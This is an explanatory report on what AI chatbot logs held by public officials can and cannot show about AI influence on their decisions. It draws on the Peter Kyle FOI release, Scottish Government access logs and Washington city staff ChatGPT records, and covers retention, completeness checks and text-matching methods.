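# What an official's chatbot logs can and cannot reveal about AI influence on decisions

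## What a chatbot log records and what it would take to show influence

A chatbot log is the stored record of a user's prompts and an AI chatbot's answers, along with any times and settings the provider saved. Ministers, police officers, judges and city staff now use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot at work. Some of their logs have reached journalists, courts and inspectors, who usually want to know whether the AI affected a public decision. The log is a natural place to start because it contains the official's own words, written when she may not have expected anyone else to read them. But it records only her conversation with the chatbot, and she made the decision outside that conversation.

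### What the providers store

The simplest log is the one a user downloads. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP archive that holds the user's conversations, other account data and a page for searching them in a browser. Holders of personal accounts can request it from their settings, but staff on the Business and Enterprise versions have to ask whoever runs the workspace. The export does not include chats the user has already deleted, and a user who moves a personal workspace into her employer's without exporting first may be unable to export it later. An overseer who relies on a personal export therefore depends on the person under scrutiny to supply it and to have kept the relevant chats.

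Organisations that pay for a managed version can retrieve more. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* shows a sample of the chat records that an organisation's reviewers can fetch from Claude Enterprise through a programming interface called the Compliance API. The record includes the chat's title, the user's email address, the model's name, and when the chat began and last changed. It also includes the text and time of each message, along with any attached files. If Claude drafted a document in the chat and then revised it, each revision has its own version number, so a reviewer can recover the earlier drafts.

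ChatGPT Enterprise produces something similar. Elastic, a company whose software collects such logs, lists fields for the text of each message, its time, the tools the assistant used and the web addresses it cited. A sample from another software vendor, Sumo Logic, records the model's name with each answer. Anthropic's *Chats*, a reference list of fields, has one model name for the whole chat, and some older chats have none, which makes it harder to rerun a prompt on the same model later.

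Anthropic keeps some Word files, presentations and PDFs only as extracted text, but the interface serves that text under the original file name. An overseer who downloads "consultants_report.docx" may therefore get the words of the report without its charts or layout.

Other records leave out the conversation. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot audit log lists the user, the time, the application, the model's name and version, and the files that Copilot opened to produce its answer. Each message appears only as an identification number, marked as a prompt or a response. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft left the text out for privacy and security reasons. Reviewers who want it have to use Purview eDiscovery, a separate Microsoft tool for legal searches. Anthropic's counterpart, the Activity Feed, records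 who created a chat or uploaded a file, and when, but not the prompts or answers, according to the company's *Compliance API FAQ*.

Both are close to an access log, which records that a device or account reached a chatbot service but not the content of the conversation. An access log can show that an official used Copilot twenty minutes before she signed a memo, but not whether she asked about the memo or something unrelated, such as train times.

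Event records and chat text are also kept for different periods. The Activity Feed keeps events for six years, but it starts only when the organisation first switches on the Compliance API and, with narrow exceptions, records nothing while the API is off. Switching the API off in the administrators' console does leave an entry. Claude Enterprise keeps chat text indefinitely by default, but the organisation can set a shorter limit and users can delete chats sooner. If a user deletes a chat, reviewers can still see that it existed and when she deleted it, but the content is gone. If a reviewer deletes the chat through the API, it no longer appears in the list at all.

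OpenAI's compliance logs platform keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises organisations that want a longer record to download the logs continuously. An inspector who needs these logs two months after a decision can get them only if someone downloaded them before the 30 days ran out.

### What shapes an answer without appearing beside it

Even a complete transcript may omit part of the model's input. Providers and employers can place system instructions before a conversation. These tell the model how to behave, and the user normally never sees them. The Claude chat record allows only two roles for a message, user and assistant, so it has no place for such instructions, and Elastic's list of fields for ChatGPT messages has none either. If a hospital authority instructed its chatbot always to stress cost savings, the log of a single chat would show that emphasis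 but not where it came from.

An overseer who knows to ask can recover some of the context missing from a chat log. Claude lets users group chats into "projects" that share custom instructions and reference documents. The record of a chat includes the project's identifier, so an overseer who requests the chat should also request the project. For longer sessions in which Claude operates software tools, Anthropic supplies transcripts of prompts, answers and tool results, but leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning and the definitions of the tools.

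Memory is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information that the system draws from her past chats. In OpenAI's example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when she later asks what to have for lunch. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes how a background process called "dreaming" selects useful details from the chat history. OpenAI's guidance on memory also warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Suppose a minister tells ChatGPT in January that balancing the budget is her priority, the system saves this, and she deletes the chat. An answer in March may focus on the budget because of that memory, and a reader who has only the March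 chat would attribute that focus to the model.

The reader also cannot assume that memory was on. ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat with or without personalisation. According to OpenAI, if a user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat in her history, even if it began without personalisation. Elastic's list includes a flag for whether a chat was temporary at the time of each event, and an overseer with access to an organisation's logs should ask for that flag.

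Many chatbots search the web or an organisation's files before they answer. Copilot's audit record names the files and ChatGPT's logs can list the cited addresses, but these don't show what the sources said at the time. If someone has since edited a file, an overseer who opens it will see a different version from the one the chatbot used. Transcripts of Claude's tool sessions do keep the text a tool returned, cut off by default at 10,000 bytes per entry, though a reviewer can request more. Those transcripts omit images and PDFs or replace them with placeholders.

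Chatbots commonly let a user edit an earlier prompt or ask for a new answer, which splits the conversation into branches. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, an unofficial guide to export formats, reports that ChatGPT's conversation file is structured as a graph, in which a message can have more than one successor. A printout shows only one path through that graph. If an official regenerated an answer four times until one suited her, the discarded answers would be good evidence that she was looking for a particular conclusion, but the printout would omit them. OpenAI's export instructions do not specify which discarded branches the file keeps, and Anthropic's field list has no link from a message to the one it replaced. An overseer is better off with the original data file than with a PDF or screenshots, though even that file may be incomplete. None of these records will include chats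 that the official held on another account or that her department withheld.

### Exposure, uptake and influence

People who discuss a released log tend to confuse three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Exposure means the AI produced an answer and the official could have read it. Uptake means something from the answer appears in the official's document, statement or decision. Influence means the decision, or the reasons for it, would have been different without the answer.

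A log with text and times will usually show whether an answer was shown to the official, but not whether she read it, because none of these records tracks a reader's eyes or scrolling. The times help a little. Anthropic records when the user sent a prompt and when the model finished its answer, so the gap between an answer and the next prompt is the most time she could have spent on the finished text before replying. Four seconds is too short to read a thousand words, although she could have read some of them as they appeared or come back to them later. A follow-up question about a particular point in the answer is much better evidence that she read it.

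Showing that an official used a chatbot's answer requires comparing the log with a document she wrote later and finding a distinctive match. An unusual statistic or a citation to a report that does not exist is strong evidence, but a stock phrase about difficult choices proves nothing. The matching words must also be absent from her prompt, because an official who pastes in her own paragraph for tidying gets her own ideas back. Even then, the chatbot and the official may have taken the same sentence independently from the same public report.

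Showing influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot's answer. The answer influenced the official if, with everything else in her situation unchanged, she would have made a different decision or had different reasons without it. An overseer can observe the decision she made and can sometimes establish her reasons. Even a complete log can't show what she would have decided without the answer, or why, because that never happened. The overseer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as an earlier draft, comparable decisions by officials who did not consult a chatbot, or the official's own account.

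"Everything else unchanged" includes the other advice she was going to receive. If a colleague would have made the same point the next day, the chatbot's answer may only have meant that she heard it sooner.

The evidence gets harder to find at each step, but influence does not require uptake. An answer that convinces an official to abandon a plan may leave no words in any document. A clerk may also paste a whole letter from a chatbot to announce a decision her manager made the week before, in which case uptake is extensive but has no effect on the decision.

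### One log and three histories

In an invented case, a health minister asks ChatGPT for arguments for closing a small hospital. ChatGPT lists falling patient numbers, the cost of a new roof and the better safety record of larger surgical units. Two weeks later she closes the hospital. The log contains one prompt, one answer and their times, which are consistent with at least three different accounts of how she made the decision.

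She may have already decided to close the hospital. Perhaps she had told the finance ministry so in the spring, and on that Tuesday she needed material for a speech. A letter or minute dated before the chat would show this, and D₁ would equal D₀. If she then used the safety argument in her speech, that would be uptake. It would be influence only if safety also became one of her reasons for the closure.

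She may have been undecided, or inclined to keep the hospital open, until the point about surgical safety persuaded her. To check this, the overseer would look for a note from before the chat in which she leans towards keeping the hospital open, and a later document in which she says safety changed her mind. Even with both documents, if her department's own briefing made the same argument when it arrived on the Thursday, two days after the chat, she might well have changed her mind then without ChatGPT.

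The minister may also never have read the answer. She might have shut the laptop to take a phone call and, two weeks later, signed a recommendation that her civil servants had written without any chatbot. A follow-up prompt about the roof would rule this out, but the lack of one would not confirm it, since people often read an answer and type nothing more. To find out whether she read it, the overseer would need a record from the device, a witness, or the minister's own testimony.

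The most useful extra fact is a dated record of the minister's view before she typed the prompt. It helps an overseer distinguish a minister who had already decided from one whom the chatbot persuaded. But a minister who was undecided may never have read the chatbot's answer, so the overseer also needs evidence that she read it.

The wording of the prompt is a poor substitute for either. A minister who asks for "arguments for closing" a hospital may have already decided to close it, or she may want to save it and be asking for the strongest case against her position.

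### Reliance, framing effects and value drift

Influence concerns one answer and one decision. Overseers also ask about three more specific things, and each calls for its own comparison.

Reliance is how far a person's final judgement follows the AI's advice instead of their own. Measuring it requires the person's judgement before the advice, the advice itself, and their judgement afterwards. If the minister rated the case for closure at three out of ten, and then at eight after ChatGPT recommended closure, she moved towards the advice. If she had started at eight and stayed there, her agreement with the chatbot wouldn't show whether she had relied on it. Experiments on advice therefore ask for a first opinion, which a log rarely contains. In the hospital example, the minister asked for arguments on one side and got them, so there is hardly any advice to rely on. Reliance would only properly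 be in question if she had then asked whether she should close the hospital.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how options are worded, ordered, emphasised or left out. Showing one requires comparing responses to two presentations of the same facts. "Ninety-six patients in a hundred survive" and "four in a hundred die" describe the same surgical unit, and a minister may react to them differently, but the log contains only the version she got. In a replay test, the overseer sends the logged prompt to a model again, often reworded, to see how far the answer depends on the wording or the model. If a neutral question about the hospital's future brings up the travel times of elderly patients and the minister's question did not, her prompt probably caused the omission. But the test can't show how she would have responded to the other answers. And unless the overseer uses the same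 system instructions, saved memory and model version, a difference between the old answer and the new one may have nothing to do with the rewording.

Value drift is a gradual change in what a decision-maker treats as important or acceptable. Detecting it requires comparing an official's decisions over months or years, and they must be similar enough to show a change in her priorities. It also requires a comparison group of officials who faced the same pressures without the chatbot. A minister who gave great weight to travel times in her first year and barely mentions them in her third may have absorbed the emphasis of several hundred chatbot answers. Her budget may also have been cut, or she may have learned from earlier closures that patients coped. ChatGPT's memory complicates the comparison further, because the system adapts its answers to what she has told it before. If her prompts and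 its answers grow more alike over two years, that may be because the chatbot has adapted to her.

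## Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history and what its disclosure left out

In March 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released prompts that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT, along with the answers. The magazine New Scientist had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives anyone the right to request recorded information from a public body. It believed this was the first test anywhere of whether such laws cover conversations with a chatbot. DSIT published its replies at each stage, so readers can trace how much of Kyle's log never reached the public.

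### From a full export to seven prompts

On 14 January 2025 New Scientist asked for Kyle's entire ChatGPT history, in the format OpenAI provides when users export their data. The magazine argued that because Kyle had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT as technology secretary, the history was government information even if he owned the account.

DSIT refused the request on 11 February. Section 12 of the Act lets a department like DSIT refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours' work. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) describes the export as a web page with the chats, a data file with metadata about them, and any attachments. Kyle had used ChatGPT both privately and as a minister, and officials considered that the department "held" only the ministerial part. They calculated that converting the data file and separating the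 ministerial material from the private would exceed the cost limit.

The same letter suggested requesting instead a "plain text copy" of what Kyle had typed as secretary of state, with ChatGPT's answers, which officials could supply because they could copy it from the web page. DSIT received a request in the suggested words the same day and answered it on 11 March.

The press reported that the new wording excluded Kyle's personal chats. The wording also excluded the data file, which is easier to miss because "plain text" sounds like a choice of format. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven prompts and seven answers, with no dates, times, model names, settings or markers between chats. A reader can't tell whether Kyle typed the prompts in one evening or over six months, or even whether he typed them before New Scientist asked for his history.

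### What the seven prompts show

Kyle told ChatGPT that he was the secretary of state and asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, then which of them had the most listeners. He also asked, "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum".

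The release is good evidence that Kyle was exposed to ChatGPT's answers. His question about listeners suggests that he read at least part of one, since "which of those" makes sense only to someone who knows there was a list. The repeated question about digital inclusion is harder to interpret. ChatGPT's first answer included a five-point list and its second was a single paragraph, so Kyle may have asked again to get something shorter. Or he may have asked again a month later because he had forgotten the first time. Timestamps would probably let an overseer tell which.

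The question about small businesses comes closest to policy. It assumes that adoption is slow, and ChatGPT agreed, listing ten causes that included cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support. It also suggested remedies without being asked, including grants, training programmes and partnerships with technology companies. If DSIT later announced a training programme, that would be weak evidence that ChatGPT's answer had influenced it, because a technology ministry would probably consider training anyway. It is easier to check whether Kyle followed the podcast advice, because ChatGPT named four shows and his appearances are public. Even if he appeared on one of them, though, a producer might have invited him regardless of ChatGPT's advice.

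Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, ran the small-business prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025). DSIT had not said which model Kyle used. Willison expected such a broad question to return roughly the average of what people had published before the model's training data ended, which he put at September 2023. He was criticizing the prompt and made no claim about Kyle's decisions. He pointed out that the log doesn't show how much Kyle relied on the answers. Kyle might have asked out of idle curiosity and then consulted his policy team and outside experts, or he might have based policy on what ChatGPT told him.

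The government's account is closer to the first of these. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* quotes a spokesperson who said that ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice Kyle routinely received from officials. That is plausible, but it comes from the government he belonged to. To check it, an overseer would need the department's briefings on AI in small businesses and would need to know whether Kyle saw them before or after he asked ChatGPT. The release does not date the prompt, so even the full set of briefings would not show which came first.

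### Who separated official from personal use

DSIT decided which of Kyle's chats were official by judging whether each one related to the department's role or functions. It cited a tribunal decision that there must be "an appropriate connection" between information and the authority said to hold it. In its replies, DSIT did not identify who applied this test to each chat or mention any check by someone outside the department.

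Many of a minister's chats would be hard to classify. If a technology secretary asks on a Sunday evening whether social media harms teenagers, he may be preparing for work or just have read an article about it. A cabinet minister also takes part in collective decisions about tax and welfare, which are not DSIT's functions, and he has to consider his constituents and party. A chat about any of these could change his mind about a public question and still fall outside the department's test.

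The result is selective disclosure, in which someone with an interest in how a record reads chooses which part to release. This can happen without bad faith. The Act covers only information that the department holds, so somebody had to separate those chats from the personal ones. But if officials classify doubtful cases as personal, the published log will look tamer than the minister's actual use, and outsiders can't tell.

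Kyle's own remarks give reason to wonder whether the seven disclosed prompts are his full ChatGPT history. According to City AM, he told the website PoliticsHome in January 2025 that he used ChatGPT to understand where an innovation came from, who developed it and which organisations were behind it. None of the seven prompts is about anything like that. The Independent reported that he said he used ChatGPT "often", and seven prompts are few for a frequent user. Perhaps he was counting personal use, or had deleted the other chats, or kept them on a second account. He may also have exaggerated.

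DSIT could have cleared up some of this without publishing more of the chats by giving the number of chats in the export, the number it classed as personal, and the dates of the first and last. The seven published prompts would be most of the record if Kyle had typed only ten, but if he had typed two thousand, the completeness of the disclosure would depend almost entirely on how officials had classified the rest. In that case, it would be worth having an independent person read a sample of the chats classed as personal.

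### The requests that followed

On 10 April 2025 DSIT published replies to two further requests, and the replies are difficult to reconcile. One request was for the official ChatGPT prompts of all the department's ministers. DSIT pointed to the Kyle release and said that the other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The other request was for the prompts that four of those ministers had put to ChatGPT "and other generative AI systems". DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as vexatious. In this area of law, a department can call a request vexatious, even if the requester has no malice, when answering it would be a "grossly oppressive" burden.

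The four ministers may have used a chatbot other than ChatGPT, which would make both replies true. Alternatively, officials may have copied text into the second reply from another letter. The reply advises the requester to narrow the search to an email with a particular subject line, although the request did not mention emails. The same advice appears in DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), a refusal to release internal messages about the New Scientist story, where it makes sense. An overseer should therefore be cautious about treating the department's confirmation as proof that four ministers were using AI.

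DSIT also turned down a request for the chatbot records of all UK ministers, including dates and times. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that even finding out whether the department held the records would exceed the cost limit. DSIT suggested that the requester name a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. The advice is reasonable but hard to follow for someone trying to find out which ministers use which chatbots.

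Someone asked DSIT for transcripts of ministers' conversations with ChatGPT through government email accounts between 1 December 2024 and 17 March 2025. DSIT's *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) reports that the department held none. Kyle's seven prompts must therefore either date from before December or come from an account registered to another address. A private account would fit the mix of personal and official chats in his export. If he used one, an overseer who searched only government accounts for that period would have concluded that the technology secretary did not use ChatGPT.

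The law on private accounts is still unsettled in some countries. A US appeals court has rejected the argument that work emails need not be disclosed simply because they are in a private account. But National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* treats personal ChatGPT accounts as less clear-cut, because a government agency may never have obtained or controlled the conversations.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the Freedom of Information Act, has since issued guidance on chatbots, announced in May 2026 in ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). Most of the guidance concerns members of the public who write their requests with AI, but ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* also covers officials' own use. If staff use AI for work, the Act covers the prompts as well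 as the output. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. It should also move official information out of the tool and into its own records system, and it can't withhold a chatbot's answer merely because the answer is wrong.

This supports DSIT's decision to treat Kyle's official prompts as information under the Act. It does not guarantee release, because the cost limit, the rule on vexatious requests and the exemptions still apply. A search may also miss relevant information. In December 2025 the regulator considered a complaint from someone who had asked the Home Office about its use of ChatGPT and been told that it held no information. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) accepted this answer on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not to be correct. That is the normal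 standard in civil cases, but it does not rule out an account nobody knew about.

Once a department has admitted that it holds records, it is harder for it to take that back. HMRC, the UK tax authority, confirmed that it held information about its use of large language models, but later argued that it should neither confirm nor deny this. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that a tribunal rejected the change of position and gave HMRC 35 working days to answer properly. Requesters may therefore do well to ask whether any chatbot records exist before asking for their contents.

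### Scotland's count of zero

The Scottish Government gave a very different answer to similar requests, one of which sought every question ministers had put to ChatGPT since the start of 2024. According to its *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025), ministers had not accessed ChatGPT from government-managed devices.

This number comes from an access log. The Scottish Government had explained in another reply in April 2025 that it records attempts to reach AI websites but not the questions or answers. It keeps the access logs for six months. Officials said the zero covered the whole period of the request, but when they replied on 25 April 2025, the logs could have gone back only to late October 2024, so they had no access records for nearly ten months of that period.

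The Scottish Government told a different requester that 1,701 of its employees had visited OpenAI's website between 30 October 2024 and 21 March 2025. A visit isn't necessarily a conversation with ChatGPT, but the government could evidently detect such traffic, and its network did not block everyone. The zero for ministers is therefore fairly good evidence that they were not opening ChatGPT on their work laptops that winter.

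The count does not cover ministers' own phones. This matters because Kyle's prompts may well have come from a private account. The count also covers only ChatGPT, so it would miss a minister who preferred Claude or Google's Gemini, or who used AI inside ordinary office software. Computer Weekly reports that the UK government tried out tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, who used them to summarise emails and draft documents. A minister could do the same without visiting a chatbot's website.

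A minister can also get a chatbot's answer from someone else. If an aide puts a question to ChatGPT and reads the answer to the minister, any log will be under the aide's name. In July 2025 the Scottish Government reported that it held no transcripts for its special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers, because the advisers had confirmed that they did not use AI for government business (Scottish Government, *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*, 2025). It gave the same reason for ministers. Both statements came from the people under scrutiny, and neither covers the civil servants who write the briefings, some of whom were presumably among the 1,701.

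The statements still have some value because they cover private phones and other chatbots, which the access log does not, and because a minister who makes a false one takes a political risk. But they depend on what the minister considers government business, and DSIT had the same difficulty with Kyle's chats.

### Testing whether a log is complete

An overseer can check a log against records that other people or systems made for different purposes. The useful ones are usually exports from the official's accounts, access logs from her devices, bills, and documents she wrote.

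Bills help show which accounts exist. An expense claim or an invoice to the department may reveal a subscription that the official forgot to mention, although a free account leaves no bill. The overseer can then compare the times in the access log and the export. Suppose the official's work laptop reached ChatGPT at 9.10 on a Monday, but the export has no chat from that morning. She may have deleted the chat, used a temporary one, signed in to a second account, or opened the page and closed it again. If the export has a chat with no matching entry in the access log, she probably used her phone or a home computer. A document can reveal a chat that is missing from both, for example if a draft contains a pasted answer.

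None of this is possible with Kyle's release, because it has no timestamps to match. An overseer who can get only one thing besides the text should ask for the timestamps.

Organisations already collect some of the necessary records. When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, it took weekly usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard and asked everyone in the pilot to keep a diary of what they used it for. The diary study had a response rate of 32%. The diaries can show why people used the tool, which the dashboard can't, but they only cover the people who filled them in. Comparing the two would at least show whether some people used the tool without recording it in their diaries.

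If two records overlap, an overseer can also estimate how many sessions are missing from both. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For chatbot sessions, suppose an official's ChatGPT export contains 60 sessions and the access log for her work laptop contains 50. Thirty sessions appear in both. The laptop log therefore caught 30 of the 60 exported sessions, or half. If it caught half of all her sessions, and it caught 50, then there were about 100:

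(60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

One record contains 60 sessions and the other contains 50, with 30 appearing in both, so together they contain 80 different sessions. An estimated 20 more appear in neither.

The calculation assumes that being in one record makes a session no more or less likely to be in the other. It also depends on correct matching. If a wrong clock setting led the overseer to find only 25 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 120 even though the actual number of sessions had not changed.

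Deliberate hiding breaks the first assumption. The export covers one account on any device, and the laptop log covers any account on one device, so a session escapes both only if the official uses a different account on a different device. The method works reasonably well if she does this at random, but someone who wants to hide a conversation will change both at once. Suppose she also held 100 sensitive sessions on a private phone, under an account that nobody knew about, bringing her total to about 200. The export would still contain 60 sessions, the laptop log 50 and the overlap 30, so the estimate would still be 100, and nothing in the two records would suggest that it was wrong.

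The method works better for accidental gaps, such as chats that officials deleted while tidying up. For a suspected cover-up, the raw mismatches are more useful than the estimate. In this example, 20 sessions appear in the laptop log but not in the export. If the official has said that her export is complete, the overseer can ask her about each of those 20.

### Whether officials change what they type, or where

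An official who expects strangers to read her prompts may write them differently. She might ask for both sides of an argument when she wants only one, or ask awkward questions on her own phone. The log would then make her look more balanced than she was.

No published study appears to have compared officials' prompts before and after they learned that the public might see them. The nearest evidence in the UK concerns Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that, according to a freedom of information reply, neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025. Both have spoken of using AI outside work, and Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT in a personal capacity for "core research" and background information. This pattern would fit with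 ministers having learned from Kyle's experience to limit chatbots to personal use. But Kendall and Narayan are different people from Kyle, and they may have preferred advice from their officials anyway. The government's explanation is that ministers concentrate on directing the work and making final decisions.

There is clearer evidence that rules can shape what officials type. Villegas (2025), in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*, reports guidance telling staff to avoid terms from which someone could infer future government policy. For example, they should not ask what might happen if the Scottish Government set the driving age at 12. The stated reason was to avoid linking the government with insensitive or inappropriate output. The Scottish Government has confirmed that it issued no new guidance on ChatGPT in response to the Kyle story. A civil servant who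 follows this advice will leave few prompts about undecided policy, the prompts an overseer would most like to read. Their absence suggests that she followed the guidance, but she may still have consulted AI about policy in some other way.

Officials have moved other kinds of work beyond the reach of transparency requests. In the Canadian province of Ontario, staff of the premier, Doug Ford, kept draft policies and remarks for a cabinet meeting in Google Docs instead of secure government folders. Global News' *Premier's office files saved in Google Docs excluded from Ontario transparency requests* reports that the province's auditor general recommended that staff sign statements promising not to use personal devices or accounts. The province later changed its transparency law to exclude the records of ministers and political staff. In Australia, papers from the information regulator, OAIC,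 cite a news article about officials who set messages to delete themselves, a practice that the article's sources claimed had grown since 2022. These cases show that officials have easy alternatives to recorded channels and sometimes use them, but they don't prove a motive, since people also use Google Docs because it is convenient.

An overseer can look for changes in the log. If an official's work chats stop in the week after a newspaper requests them, or suddenly turn from policy to spelling, it is worth asking why. Chats from before the official had any reason to expect readers are probably the most candid, which is another reason to insist on dates.

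### Privacy and how long to keep the record

There are good reasons not to publish everything. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and marriages, and Kyle's export contained personal chats unrelated to his department. A prompt may also include details about someone else, such as a constituent who wrote in for help. Ford made a similar argument about his phone. In Global News' *Ontario applies new transparency law to Premier Doug Ford’s cellphone, denies access*, he accuses journalists of wanting to publish numbers and people's health records. But the order he was resisting covered only government-related calls, which weakens his argument.

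Another argument against disclosure is that officials need to be able to try out bad ideas. Pennsylvania's open records office largely accepted a version of this in February 2026, after the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. According to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026), the governor's office argued that the chats were personal working papers and internal deliberations before a decision. A lawyer for the state's newspaper association replied that each chat is still presumed public until an agency proves otherwise.

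The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) takes the opposite side. It argues that the public is entitled to see prompts because an AI's output depends partly on them, just as the public is entitled to know who helped form a policy. The comparison is persuasive for a chat that fed into a policy, but less so for half-formed questions that led nowhere. Knowing who advised a minister also reveals less than reading every word they exchanged.

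A common compromise is to keep only the chats that mattered. The US National Archives takes this approach in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether a chat is a federal record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or saved it in its own systems. Research results that nobody used are probably not records.

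This is a problem for an overseer interested in influence, because the agency has to decide whether an official relied on a chat before it decides whether to keep it, but the overseer may need the chat to find out whether she relied on it. If an answer persuaded her to drop a plan and she saved nothing, the agency could easily class the chat as unused. The guidance also allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records, those used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency might therefore lawfully delete the chat behind a draft and keep the finished document, leaving the overseer nothing to compare it with.

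Retention rules elsewhere vary widely. Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* requires the Australian state's agencies to manage prompts and responses as public records and to link AI-generated content to the final document. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) sets no single period because retention depends on each record's content and purpose. According to ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the British regulator deletes its staff's Copilot prompts and responses after seven days. This protects privacy, but few requests for the logs would arrive before they were deleted.

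A department could preserve the full export, including timestamps and discarded answers, let an inspector read it in confidence, and publish only the official chats and a count of the rest. This would keep a minister's medical questions private and still let someone independent check how officials had classified the chats. The inspector would not see chats on an undeclared account, and even a court may fail to obtain everything, as the incomplete record in the case over the cancelled US humanities grants shows.

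## City staff in Everett and Bellingham, and matching logs to official documents

In 2025 Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in the US state of Washington, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of their employees' ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. They could compare many of the chats with the letters, policies and grant applications that staff later produced, which nobody could do with Kyle's seven undated prompts.

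Sanford (2025) reported the first results for both broadcasters in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. He focused on Everett and Bellingham because they answered the requests fastest and most fully, while cities such as Seattle were still sending records in instalments. He does not consider the two cities outliers. Most of the chats are mundane, with staff debugging code, formatting spreadsheets or softening the tone of an email. State guidance asks agencies to label AI-generated documents, but none of the records Sanford reviewed included a label, so someone reading only the finished documents would not have known that staff had used ChatGPT.

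Some logs end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the employees had just heard about the request. They could have deleted chats before handing over the rest. But the release includes essays for a college class, dozens of cartoon memes and a question about how to tell whether a colleague is addicted to AI, so some employees evidently deleted little.

The logs include no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so her chats weren't saved. She considered the work "transitory" and said she now makes sure she is logged in. In Seattle, some employees used ChatGPT although the city had not authorised it. According to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026), one of them asked it to make a request for state funding "more persuasive".

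### How text matching works

In text matching, an overseer compares a chatbot's answer with a later document to see how much wording they share. She starts with the last relevant answer before the document's date and matches the two sentence by sentence, so that a paragraph the official moved is still compared with its source. She then marks every run of shared words of at least a minimum length. Five words is a reasonable minimum because shorter phrases, such as "the city will", appear in unrelated documents. The overlap is the percentage of the document's words that fall within the marked runs.

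She also lists the words the official added, cut or replaced. She has to read these changes as well as count them, because adding "not" to a sentence matters more than adding "kindly". Finally, she searches the prompt and any attached files for the shared words and sets aside any she finds there.

Suppose a council official types, "Reply to a resident who is upset about the closed footbridge. Say we will reopen it in May after repairs." ChatGPT writes four sentences, and the official edits them before sending the letter.

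| ChatGPT's answer | The letter as sent | Words in the letter | Shared with the answer | Shared, but already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for writing about the footbridge. | Unchanged | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| We understand how frustrating the closure is. | Unchanged | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| We will reopen it in May after repairs. | Unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A free shuttle could help older residents reach the shops. | From Monday, a minibus will take pensioners into town at no charge. | 12 | 0 | 0 |
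| Total | | 34 | 22 | 8 |

The letter shares 22 of its 34 words (65%) with ChatGPT's answer. Eight of those words were already in the prompt, which leaves 14, or 41% of the letter. All 14 express thanks and sympathy. The only new proposal in the answer was free transport, and the official rewrote the sentence about it, so that sentence adds nothing to the overlap. To find out whether the minibus was ChatGPT's idea, the overseer would look for an email or budget that mentioned a minibus before the chat.

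An official may borrow a chatbot's wording to express a view she already holds, or borrow its judgement about what is true, important or worth doing. High overlap between the chatbot's replies and her document, after the overseer removes words that were in her prompt, is good evidence that she borrowed wording. It doesn't show where her position came from, and she may have borrowed judgement even if the overlap is low.

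### Letters that began with a position

In February 2025, Bellingham resident Bre Garcia turned back on her way to work because her street was covered in snow. She emailed the city to complain about the lack of ploughs. An employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply "acknowledging the concerns but letting them know we did have crews out plowing". Sanford (2025) reports in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that the city added only four words to ChatGPT's text before sending it.

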